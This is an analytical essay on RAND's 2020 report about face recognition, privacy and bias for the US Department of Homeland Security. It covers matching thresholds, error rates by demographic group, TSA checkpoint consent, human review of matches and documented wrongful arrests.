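# RAND's 2020 report on face recognition, privacy and bias

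## What the report set out to do, and how face recognition works

Face recognition technology is software that compares images of faces to confirm or find out who someone is. Phones use it to unlock, border officers use it to check travelers against their passports, and police use it to identify people in photographs. *Face Recognition Technologies* (Yeung, Balebako and colleagues, 2020) describes the software's privacy and bias problems and suggests safeguards, chiefly for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, published the report on May 14, 2020.

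The four authors came from different fields. Douglas Yeung is a social psychologist at RAND who studies how people behave and communicate when they use technology. Rebecca Balebako, an information scientist, worked at RAND until 2018 and was a privacy engineer at Google by the time the report came out. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria held a fellowship in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school, where he researched "soft law", the standards and codes that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Michael Chaykowsky was a technical analyst at RAND who built data tools and models.

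RAND's researchers asked how society can benefit from face recognition while still protecting privacy, and what methods can reduce the unequal harm to people when the software gets a face wrong. The trade outlet Biometric Update reported both questions in *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says*. The researchers wrote mainly for the DHS officials who buy these systems and oversee their use, but thought the work might also be useful to developers, other agencies and other researchers.

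### Who paid, and what the authors did

DHS did not commission the report. The authors say the money was internal funding "generated from operations" of RAND's Homeland Security Research Division and that division's Acquisition and Development Program. But the division works mainly for DHS. It runs the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center under contract to the department, and sixteen of the seventeen recent sponsors that RAND now lists for the division are DHS agencies or offices, including Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Transportation Security Administration. Biometric Update's conclusion that DHS funded the study indirectly seems fair.

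The center is a federally funded research and development center, which RAND says assists the US government under a specific federal contracting rule. DHS describes the advice from its two such centers as "free from conflicts of interest caused by competition". That assurance doesn't cover every conflict of interest, because a center that sells no cameras or software has no product to promote to the department but can still depend on it for its next contract. RAND calls the center a "strategic partner" of DHS, and RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* lists acquisition support among the center's services and face recognition among the technologies it studies.

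None of this shows that DHS shaped the findings, some of which are unwelcome to a department responsible for airport and border security. The authors rank face-in-a-crowd surveillance at airports among the least accurate uses and the riskiest for privacy. RAND also sends all its research reports through peer review. If the relationship with DHS influenced the report, it more likely affected the choice of question. "How can society benefit?" assumes that it can. The recommendations in the summary likewise concern how to protect data, choose data sets and set up watchlists (galleries of people an agency is looking for or wants to keep out, which the authors call "blacklists"). None of them is to give up a particular use, so the report is best read as advice to a buyer who has more or less decided to buy the technology.

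RAND's researchers first reviewed the existing literature. From it they built what they call a heuristic, which roughly sorts uses of face recognition into four kinds by whether the person consents and whether the software compares one face with one stored image or "some" faces with many. They then worked through more detailed case studies and drew from them five "red flags", features of a system that may point to a privacy or bias problem. One is the lack of accessible redress, meaning a way for a wrongly matched person to get the error corrected.

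The authors call the project exploratory and say they did not mean it as a comprehensive introduction to privacy, bias or face recognition. They left to future work the examination of existing systems, the review of those systems' accuracy rates, and surveys of what privacy people expect when the government uses the technology. This limits how much weight their conclusions can bear. In the summary, they rank some kinds of system as "most accurate" and others as "least accurate". They based these rankings on the literature and on reasoning about types of use, without measuring how often any software made mistakes on a set of photographs.

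RAND did take up the survey. According to RAND's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security*, its researchers developed a questionnaire in 2020 on DHS uses of AI, including face recognition, and this time the department's Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the work. They surveyed 2,841 US adults, according to RAND's *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, and focused most of their analysis on face recognition because it interested DHS most.

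### From a photograph to a score

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that experts and lawmakers have no agreed definition of "face recognition", and that some definitions include software that only detects faces (to count the people passing through a hall, say) or that estimates age, sex or emotion. Yeung and colleagues focus instead on systems that establish who someone is. These mostly follow the same steps: they find a face, turn it into numbers, compare the numbers with those from another face, and decide whether the two are close enough to count as a match.

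A program called a detector locates a face in the image. It may then rotate, center and resize the face so that every face reaches the next stage in roughly the same form. According to *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2024 study by the US National Academies, current algorithms typically work on squares 112 to 256 pixels wide, while a phone camera takes pictures of around 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. The smaller images lose skin pores, single hairs and some of the small marks a human examiner would use to tell two similar people apart.

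A second program converts the small image into a string of numbers called the template. In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues did this partly by hand. A person marked points on a photograph, and a computer compared 20 distances derived from them, such as the width of the mouth. Modern systems use a neural network, a program that passes the pixels through many layers of calculation, each of which weights and combines the output of the previous layer. The resulting numbers do not correspond to mouth width or any other feature a person could name.

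Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, covering from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They adjust its weights until photos of one person yield similar templates and photos of different people yield dissimilar ones. Researchers at Facebook showed in 2014 how well this could work, using 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people, and over the following decade most of the industry dropped its older methods. Developers usually train in their own laboratories and rarely use images from the place where a customer will install the system, so a buyer can't assume that the training photos included any like its own.

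*The similarity score.* A third program, usually a simple one, compares two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score, for how alike they are. It treats each template as a vector, an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and measures the distance or angle between the two. One such measure for templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which reaches 1 when both arrows point the same way.

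Each developer picks its own scale for scores, and no standard governs what any value means. Some scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean "90 percent certain", and the National Academies warn that operators who read it that way can bias the people who review the results. A low score can mean that the two photos show different people or that they are poor photos of the same person.

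The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 shows how much face recognition depends on the picture. The technology failed to identify the bombers at the time, although government databases held their photographs. A decade later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, placed a photo of the convicted bomber in a gallery of 12 million mugshots and searched it with images from the scene. Every algorithm found him using one image, and ten ranked him first, although the image was blurred and his chin was partly hidden. All of them failed with another image, which was blurred, in shadow and taken from above. When the photographer controlled the conditions and the subject cooperated, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of a gallery that size. A buyer could not learn much from either result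 about how well the technology would work with a camera in a dim corridor.

### Two kinds of comparison, two kinds of error

The same score can serve two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the software checks the new image (the probe) against one stored image, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the software searches a collection of stored images (the gallery) for faces like the probe, and no one has to claim an identity. Yeung and colleagues call this "some-to-many" because a system may search for several faces at once, as when a camera films a crowd.

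Both tasks normally end in a decision, so the system's owner needs a threshold, a score at or above which the software declares a match. The software can't require an exact match, as a password check does, because two photos of a face are never identical.

A false positive occurs when the software declares a match between two different people. A false negative occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. Suppose that an office uses face recognition at its door and tries out the system on ten pairs of photographs. Five pairs show the same person twice, and score 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.62 (the last employee stood with a bright window behind her). Five pairs show different people, and score 0.81, 0.71, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.22 (the first two are sisters). These invented scores give the following errors:

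| Threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 (0.81 and 0.71) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 (0.81) | 1 (0.62) |
| 0.85 | 0 | 2 (0.78 and 0.62) |

No threshold eliminates both false positives and false negatives here, because one pair of photos of different people scored higher than one pair of photos of the same employee. Raising the threshold can only remove matches, so false positives fall or stay level while false negatives rise or stay level. Lowering it does the reverse. A better algorithm or better lighting can reduce both errors by widening the gap between the scores for photos of the same person and the scores for photos of different people.

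Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone whose phone fails to recognize them can try again, so a phone maker can set a high threshold to keep strangers out. On a watchlist, a false negative lets a wanted person go unnoticed, and a false positive may lead officers to stop someone with no connection to the case. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after face recognition software matched him to the suspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. That paper counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. Yeung and colleagues recommend that agencies find thresholds with "acceptable rates of false-positive facial matches" in security uses. That is sensible, but an agency also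 has to decide how many missed matches it will accept in return.

Choosing a threshold is harder for identification, because each search gives the software many chances to be wrong. If a stranger's face clears the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* stored faces yields at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*. That is about 1 percent for a gallery of 1,000, 63 percent for 100,000, and nearly 100 percent for a million. Many owners therefore have to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. The National Academies explain that the increase is usually small because the highest score among strangers rises slowly, much as the tallest person in a sample of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a sample of 1,000. Identical twins, who make up about 0.4 percent of US births, are the exception. They almost always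 score high against each other, and a threshold strict enough to separate them would reject many true matches.

Police investigations commonly use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces in the gallery, ranked by score, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right person. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the software still returns a list, and every face on it is wrong. Advice about choosing a threshold doesn't help much here. An agency can shorten the list or set a minimum score to remove some wrong faces, but this can also remove a true match with a low score. Otherwise, the agency relies on the reviewer, who may be untrained and rushed.

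A system that made none of these errors could still raise the report's concerns about privacy. The report describes privacy as a person's ability to control information about them, and defines undesirable bias as the inaccurate representation of a group of people based on characteristics such as demographic attributes.

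## Sorting uses by consent and type of comparison

Yeung and colleagues intend their heuristic of consent and comparison type to give a rough idea of how accurate a system will be and how much it threatens privacy. An official can apply it before anyone has built the system. The four examples that the authors rate fit into a two-by-two table:

| | One-to-one | Some-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| **With consent** | Passport check at a border: most accurate, lowest privacy risk | Visa screening: medium accuracy, low privacy risk |
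| **Without consent** | Detainee identification: medium accuracy, high privacy risk | Search for faces in an airport crowd: least accurate, high privacy risk |

RAND's summary states both the consent status and the type of comparison only for the passport check. The other three positions follow from the ratings and from remarks about similar uses. RAND classes surveillance cameras as identification and mug shots as verification, so a crowd search belongs on the right and a detainee's photograph probably on the left. Visa screening, with its low privacy risk and medium accuracy, fits only the remaining cell. This placement also makes practical sense, because a consulate may want to know whether an applicant has applied before under another name.

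The privacy risk rating depends only on consent. The accuracy rating falls one step without consent, and another step when the software searches a gallery.

Detainee identification doesn't fit the rule neatly. If a detainee gives a name, officers can compare his face with the photo on file under that name, but if he refuses or lies, they have to search the database. The Perpetual Line-Up's *VI. Recommendations*, part of a Georgetown study of police face recognition, describes an "Arrest and Identify" search, in which police add an arrested person's mug shot to a database and run it against the database at the same time. That is a one-to-many search without consent, so it falls in the same category as scanning an airport crowd. Yet it should be much more accurate than a crowd search, because police took the picture at close range with the person facing the camera.

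### More comparisons, more false matches

Searching a gallery is harder than checking one face, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the formula from the previous section puts the chance of a false match per search at about 1 percent for a gallery of 10,000 faces and about 63 percent for a gallery of a million.

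Independence here means that one false match doesn't make another more likely. Real false matches aren't independent, because one man may look like hundreds of people in the gallery and another like nobody. Either way, searching a gallery of a million yields one false match on average. But if one search in 100 produced 100 false matches and the other 99 produced none, the average would still be one per search, though only 1 percent of searches would produce any. The 63 percent is therefore more likely too high than too low, and the errors will be concentrated on particular people and, as the evidence on bias shows, on particular groups.

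A crowd multiplies the comparisons again, which is the point of the report's term "some-to-many". If cameras film 50,000 people in a day and the software compares each of them with a watchlist of 10,000, it makes 500 million comparisons and produces about 500 false matches. If ten people on the watchlist walk through that day and the software spots eight of them, officers get 508 alarms, of which about one in 64 is correct. To cut the false alarms to five a day, the airport would need a threshold that allows only one false match per 100 million comparisons. With blurred pictures from a ceiling camera, that threshold might also reject most of the eight correct matches.

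The type of comparison also changes who can suffer from an error. At a passport gate, a false positive can occur only when someone carries another person's passport, so an honest traveler can only experience a false negative. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) lists the possible consequences as a repeat scan, extra screening and, at worst, a refusal to let the traveler through to the gates. With a watchlist, any honest passer-by can become a false positive. If the software mistakes someone for a suspect, the consequences listed in the paper range from a missed flight to a false arrest.

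The two columns of the table mark a real difference, but "many" can mean 200 passengers booked on a flight or 12 million mug shots. At the invented error rate, searching the 200 passengers would produce a false match about once in 5,000 searches, while each search of the 12 million mug shots would produce twelve on average. An official who knows only that a system is "some-to-many" can't tell whether its errors will be manageable or overwhelming. She would learn much more from the size of the gallery and the number of faces the owner expects to check each day, both of which are usually known before purchase.

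### Consent and a good photograph

Yeung and colleagues write that systems that obtain consent are more accurate than those that don't. This is plausible for typical systems. People who agree to a scan usually stop, look at the camera and take off their sunglasses, and they have often supplied a decent photo for the gallery. People who have not agreed may be walking past with their heads down. The Federation of American Scientists also reports much lower accuracy with uncooperative subjects and surveillance images.

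However, the software works only from the image, so its accuracy depends on pose, lighting, distance and camera rather than on whether the person consented. A jail can get a good image by photographing a prisoner against a plain wall without his consent, while a customer who willingly opens a bank account by phone may send a dim selfie taken from below.

The Boston Marathon test shows the same thing with real pictures. Every algorithm found the bomber with one image from the scene and missed him with another, even though he had consented to neither and the gallery was the same.

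This matters to a buyer because getting people's consent would not make matches more accurate, although the report's wording suggests it would. If an airport put up signs asking people to consent to the cameras in its departure hall, and everyone who walked in agreed, the cameras would still film them from above, in motion and partly hidden behind each other. The privacy problem would be smaller, but false matches would continue as before. An agency could also get better pictures, and so improve accuracy, by compelling people to stand still and face a camera, even though this would involve less consent.

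It would be better to assess cooperation and consent separately, because whether people will pose for a well-placed camera affects accuracy, while whether they know about the scan and can refuse it affects privacy. The report's table includes consent but not cooperation, and uses consent to judge both accuracy and privacy. This works when consent and cooperation go together, as at a passport gate, but is misleading when they don't.

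### Does accuracy cost privacy?

The first set of findings in Yeung and colleagues' report contradicts its own heading, "Every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy". In their four examples, a more accurate kind of use never carries a greater privacy risk than a less accurate one. The most accurate systems carry the lowest risk, and the least accurate carry a high one. Detainee identification and visa screening both have medium accuracy, but one carries a high risk and the other a low one.

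An organization can rarely choose between kinds of use. A passport gate does better than a crowd search on both counts, but it can't find a fugitive who is meeting a friend in the arrivals hall. The ratings therefore compare systems that do different jobs. They don't show what happens when the owner of one system tries to make it more accurate, which is where a trade-off might arise.

In the previous section's office door example, an employee with a bright window behind her scored only 0.62 against her stored photo. The owner could store several photos of each employee, in different light and with and without glasses, so that at least one would probably resemble her on any given morning. This would reduce false negatives, but the office would hold several times as many face images, which someone could steal or put to another use. Human review can create a similar risk. The authors warn that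 it may require an agency to store full-face images or video, because a reviewer can't check a match by comparing two strings of numbers.

Other improvements don't reduce privacy. The owner could hang a blind in the window, move the camera to eye level, or buy a better algorithm that works from the same photos. She could also delete the photos of people who have left the company, which would reduce both the chance of a false match and the number of people whose faces she keeps on file. An owner who believes that every gain in accuracy requires a loss of privacy may give up privacy without trying these improvements first.

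"Every system requires" is therefore an overstatement, but a narrower claim holds. Once an owner has made the improvements that don't reduce privacy, further gains in accuracy often require more data about people's faces, and the owner has to decide whether those gains justify the loss of privacy. The narrower claim is a useful warning about how to run a system.

Another conflict seems more serious, though the ratings don't show it. At a passport gate the traveler wants the software to recognize her, so a better algorithm serves both her and the border agency. In a crowd she may prefer not to be identified, and there accuracy itself takes away her control over information about her. A crowd system that never failed could record where she went all day, whereas one that failed half the time would lose track of her between cameras. If algorithms keep improving, crowd searches will move up from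 "least accurate" and their privacy risk will grow, so an agency shouldn't treat better test results as an answer to objections about privacy.

### The airport checkpoint

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens air passengers in the United States, uses face recognition at its checkpoints. An officer starts a device that photographs the traveler, and software compares the picture with the photo on the traveler's ID. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, TSA had more than 2,100 of these devices at over 250 airports by mid-2025 and planned to expand to more than 430 airports. This seems to be the same kind of comparison as the passport check, and Biometric Update's account of the RAND report mentions airport security alongside passport checks among the most accurate uses.

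TSA's written policy would also justify the word "consent". Travelers may decline the photo and have an officer check their identity another way, and the agency promises that this takes no longer and that they keep their place in line. In one respect this is better than the consent in visa screening, where an applicant who refuses to supply a photograph is unlikely to get a visa.

But travelers may not know that they can refuse. In a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants TSA to halt the program, Buolamwini and colleagues analyzed 420 of the 864 traveler accounts the group had collected since 2023. The 420 accounts covered flights from 91 airports after March 1, 2024, when TSA considered the program fully operational. Of these travelers, 233 reported seeing no sign about the right to opt out, and 311 reported receiving no clear information about the program.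 Only four said that an officer had asked for their consent.

Of the 174 people who did not ask to opt out, 83 did not know that they could, 48 said the device had scanned them before they had a chance to object, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. Only eight simply answered "no". Another 237 people did ask, of whom 195 succeeded, 29 failed, and the rest were not sure what had happened. Some who asked met resistance. Across the whole survey, 23 people reported that officers had given them false information, such as that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them "on a list".

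These figures can't be read as percentages of all travelers. The League recruited respondents through its website, social media, email and newsletters, in a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse. More than half of the respondents asked to opt out, which is very unlikely to be true of all passengers. People with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so the survey probably overstates how often officers are rude or obstructive. It is harder to guess how the recruitment affected the answers about whether people knew they could opt out. Readers of the group's newsletters should know more about this than most people, but some respondents may have filled in the form because they had just learned that they could have refused.

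The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, also reviewed the program and recommended in a May 2025 report that the scans stay voluntary. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the staff found only 97 complaints to TSA that mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, although TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day. This is weak evidence that passengers were satisfied, because TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, and travelers who believe a scan is compulsory have no obvious reason to complain that nobody offered them a choice. Neither the complaints nor the survey can establish what share of passengers knew they could refuse. TSA could find out by asking a random sample of passengers just past the checkpoint.

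Even so, the survey is enough to show that the checkpoint has no fixed place in the report's table. If one traveler knows she can refuse the scan and another in the same line thinks she can't, the first scan belongs in the top row and the second in the bottom row, next to detainee identification. An official who reads only the written policy will put both in the best cell. The software will be equally accurate for both travelers, given equally good pictures, which is further evidence that its accuracy doesn't come from consent.

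DHS has made this mistake itself. In a 2020 assessment of the checkpoint scans, the department acknowledged a risk that passengers would not know TSA was photographing them. It judged the risk "mitigated", partly because a passenger has to pose, which makes the process "completely overt and obvious". But a passenger who poses for the camera may not know that she can decline to be photographed. The department relied on signs and public information to tell passengers this, and many of the League's respondents never saw a sign.

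TSA also runs a one-to-many program, PreCheck Touchless ID, for members of its trusted-traveler program. The software compares a traveler's face with a gallery of DHS-held photos of everyone due to travel through the airport that day. If the gallery covers 50,000 people, the invented error rate of one in a million gives about a 5 percent chance of a false match per search. Today such an error might confuse one passenger with another. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that if TSA later added a watchlist of suspects to the gallery, the same error could lead officers to treat an innocent traveler as a suspect. The consent, the camera and the type of comparison would all stay the same, so the program's place in the table would not change.

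### Investigation and surveillance

Another weakness of Yeung and colleagues' table is that it puts most police uses in a single cell. A later RAND report on law enforcement, *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), separates investigation from surveillance. Detectives are investigating when they try to name a robber from a picture, while officers who film everyone in a square to look for a wanted person are conducting surveillance. The table doesn't separate the two, because in both cases nobody consents and the software searches a gallery.

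One search for the robber in a gallery of a million makes a million comparisons, while the day of filming at the airport made 500 million. The two uses also put different people at risk. Surveillance can falsely match anyone who walks past, while an investigation can falsely match only people whose photos are in the gallery, though they are exposed every time the police run a search, wherever they are. If a department runs 1,000 searches a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a particular person in the gallery, that person's yearly risk is about one in 1,000. At that rate, a department with a large gallery would wrongly match many people each year.

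For a regulator, then, the distinction that Peterson and colleagues draw is more useful than the question of consent, which police will nearly always answer the same way. Some investigations can still cause harm, however. The Perpetual Line-Up contrasts searching an arrested person's mug shot, where the state has a strong interest in knowing who it is holding, with searching a video still or a secretly taken photograph, which the subject may never learn about. Police could use an offense as minor as jaywalking as a pretext for the second kind of search to identify a peaceful protester. A rule restricting surveillance would permit this unless it also specified which offenses were serious enough to justify a search in an investigation.

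## Bias: who is wrongly matched, and why

Yeung and colleagues define undesirable bias as the "inaccurate representation of a group of people", which sounds like a description of data. A training set with very few Black women represents them inaccurately, and so does a watchlist that names members of one group for offenses that police overlook in another.

People who call face recognition biased usually mean that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, which is how the Federation of American Scientists uses the word. Others mean that its use harms some people more than others. The same false match may delay one person by five minutes and cause another to lose a job. A shop that puts its cameras mainly in Black neighborhoods also exposes more Black customers to errors, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

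RAND's report warns that biased results can hurt some ethnic and racial groups, according to Biometric Update. But its definition of bias mentions neither errors nor harm. An official who applied it literally could confirm that every group appears in the training data in the right proportion, then approve a system that wrongly matches one group ten times as often as another. She should check the data, the error rates and the consequences separately, because fixing one may not fix the others.

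### How unequal the errors are

RAND's summary gives no error rates for any group. The main evidence at the time came from NIST, which published a test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers in December 2019. According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, the test was the first study to compare demographic groups in one-to-many searches. *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (Harwell, 2019) reported that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men, and that Native Americans had the highest false positive rate.

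*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, arguing that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences between groups. Both accounts can be true, because NIST let anyone submit an algorithm, so the 189 included poor ones, and even a large ratio between two tiny error rates may amount to very few errors. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* also noted that the most accurate one-to-many algorithms did not have the high false positive rates for African American women that others had.

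Newer NIST figures are less reassuring. The Federation of American Scientists examined one-to-one comparison results from March 2025. NIST had compared more than a billion pairs of good photos of different people, using country of origin as a rough stand-in for race. The best algorithm wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Among the ten best algorithms, the average false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

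One in 50 is an extreme case, though not a negligible rate. NIST compared people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than two people picked at random. Small groups also produce noisy estimates, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds a ratio between racial groups of only about 1.5. He said this in a private conversation and has a commercial interest in the answer, so NIST's figures deserve more weight. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a ratio of 23 applies to every camera and every country.

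More accurate algorithms do not always treat groups more equally. The Federation compared at least four versions of the software from each of eight leading companies. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the ratios for race, sex and age over time. Sensetime's ratios grew, and the other four companies had mixed results.

NIST found that false negative rates differed much less between groups than false positive rates did. An honest traveler at a passport gate or TSA checkpoint risks only a false negative, so it would be good news for travelers if DHS showed that its checkpoint software recognizes every group about equally well. But that would be poor evidence that the same software would be fair when searching a crowd for suspects, where false positives also matter.

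### The British police test

Police in the United Kingdom search a national database of more than 19 million custody photos. The government asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test Cognitec's search software. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women "at certain settings".

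The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the details. The testers used photos of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 images with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers also searched for people who were not in the gallery, and counted how often the software returned at least one wrong face above the threshold:

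| Threshold | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Right person found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The hundredfold ratio comes from the 0.80 row. The 9.9 percent is uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. The laboratory's standard error implies a plausible range of about 5 to 15 percent.

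As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, false positives fall for everyone, but the ratio between Black and white women grows from about 5 to 12 to 100. A critic or a defender of the software could therefore choose results that support their case. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the missed matches become unequal. The software found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91 percent of the white ones and 87 percent of the Black ones. False positives may reappear in police work because the real gallery is about 100 times as large and the pictures are often worse.

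The 9.9 percent is the chance that a search for a Black woman who isn't in the gallery will return somebody else, not a Black woman's chance of becoming a suspect. The false match doesn't harm her, but it puts at risk the person whose custody photo resembles hers, who will usually belong to the same group.

Who gets wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the mix of people in the searches had followed police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up about 7 percent of the arrests but 27 percent of the wrong faces ranked first. Black women made up 1 percent of the arrests and 9 percent of the wrong faces, and white men made up 69 percent and 29 percent. So the software shifted errors away from white men and toward the other two groups. White men were still the largest group among the wrong faces, though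 they had been only 4 percent when the searches covered all groups equally. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

### What better training data can fix

One of the RAND report's red flags is poor training data that can perpetuate human bias. If few of the photos show Black women, training does little to separate one Black woman's template from another's, so photos of two different Black women will tend to get high similarity scores.

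There is good evidence that unbalanced training data contributes to bias. A 2011 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. In NIST's 2019 test, algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. After *Gender Shades* showed in 2018 that Microsoft's software did poorly on Black women, Microsoft quickly improved those results by rebalancing its data, although that software guessed a person's sex and didn't recognize individuals.

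Equal numbers of photos don't guarantee equal results. The BUPT-Balancedface data set has as many Asian, Indian and African faces as white ones, but other researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently filled more of the frame. Some experiments with balanced data have still produced unequal error rates, and a few produced fairer results with less balanced data. Possible reasons are that hair covers more of women's faces and that darker skin needs different lighting to bring out the shape of a face. There is also no agreed list of groups to balance, so a developer who counts "Asian" as one group may have thousands of Chinese faces and hardly any Vietnamese ones.

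The British results support the same conclusion. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black men produced false positives 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for Asian men and 9.9 percent for Black women. A general shortage of Black faces in the training data can't explain that pattern on its own.

RAND's advice to consider the "composition and size" of training sets is sound but difficult for a buyer to follow. Companies rarely disclose which photos they used, and even a buyer who had that information wouldn't know how well the software performs. She can instead ask for error rates by group, measured on photos like those she will use and at the threshold she intends to set. If the results are bad, the developer may be able to improve them by training on more varied photos, though this would mean some loss of privacy for the people in them.

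### The person who checks the match

Agencies often answer worries about bias by promising that a human will review every match. RAND was right to treat this as a red flag too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 US adults to act as reviewers. In each of two tasks, they compared a surveillance picture of a suspect with three faces that the software had supposedly found. All three people were presumably innocent, and participants could answer "none of them".

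In the first task, each face came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the suspect, rating it 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But participants who accused someone chose the three faces almost equally often, regardless of score.

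The second task replaced the scores with random background details. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. These details did affect the choice. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 percent chose the man with the similar crimes. Another 26 percent chose the man who had been in prison at the time, which suggests that many participants were not reading closely. Most also failed an attention check at the end.

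In the first task, 74 percent of participants picked an innocent person, and in the second, 57 percent did. These figures don't measure the effect of the scores or the background details, because no comparison group saw the faces alone. The tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were all white in the first and all Black in the second. Since 69 percent of participants were white and people are generally worse at recognizing faces of other races, this difference may explain why only the background details changed whom participants picked.

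The participants had no professional experience, and trained examiners tend to be more cautious. However, Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which even professional examiners made errors about 30 percent of the time, and a finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Their main suggestions are easy to adopt. An agency could hide the scores and criminal records until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and shuffle the order of the faces. It could also add a few people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, so that picking one of them would be an obvious mistake.

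Human review can also pass on the software's bias or add to it. If the software returns more wrong matches from one group, a reviewer who rejects nine in ten wrong matches from every group will still let more through from that one. If the reviewer also finds that group's faces harder to tell apart, he will reject fewer than nine in ten of its wrong matches, which adds to the bias.

The known wrongful arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people, show how badly review of matches can fail. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. New York's police department has a unit that reviews matches and tells detectives to treat them only as leads. Its officers still arrested Trevis Williams when the victim identified him in a set of photos, even though the victim had at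 first described someone eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. Relying on witnesses to confirm a match is risky because the software selects people who look like the suspect, and a witness may make the same mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists counts too few cases to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Some of it may arise because police search for Black suspects more often or are quicker to arrest them. White people are also at risk. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

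By November 2025, British police chiefs had received no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, told them that officers took no action without "carefully reviewing results". A year later, the police inspectorate found that officers were not always so careful, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the inspection. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further inquiries before they acted on it. Others searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match and took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

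### Watchlists and thresholds

RAND's remaining advice is to design watchlists that avoid bias and to find thresholds with acceptable rates of false positives. In an invented example, cameras scan a crowd of 100,000 people, split evenly between groups A and B, and software compares their faces with a watchlist. The software wrongly matches 0.1 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B, so it produces 50 false alerts for A and 500 for B.

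The overall false positive rate is 0.55 percent. An agency that saw only this figure might find it acceptable, even though group B's rate is ten times group A's. A limit on false positives should therefore apply to each group separately.

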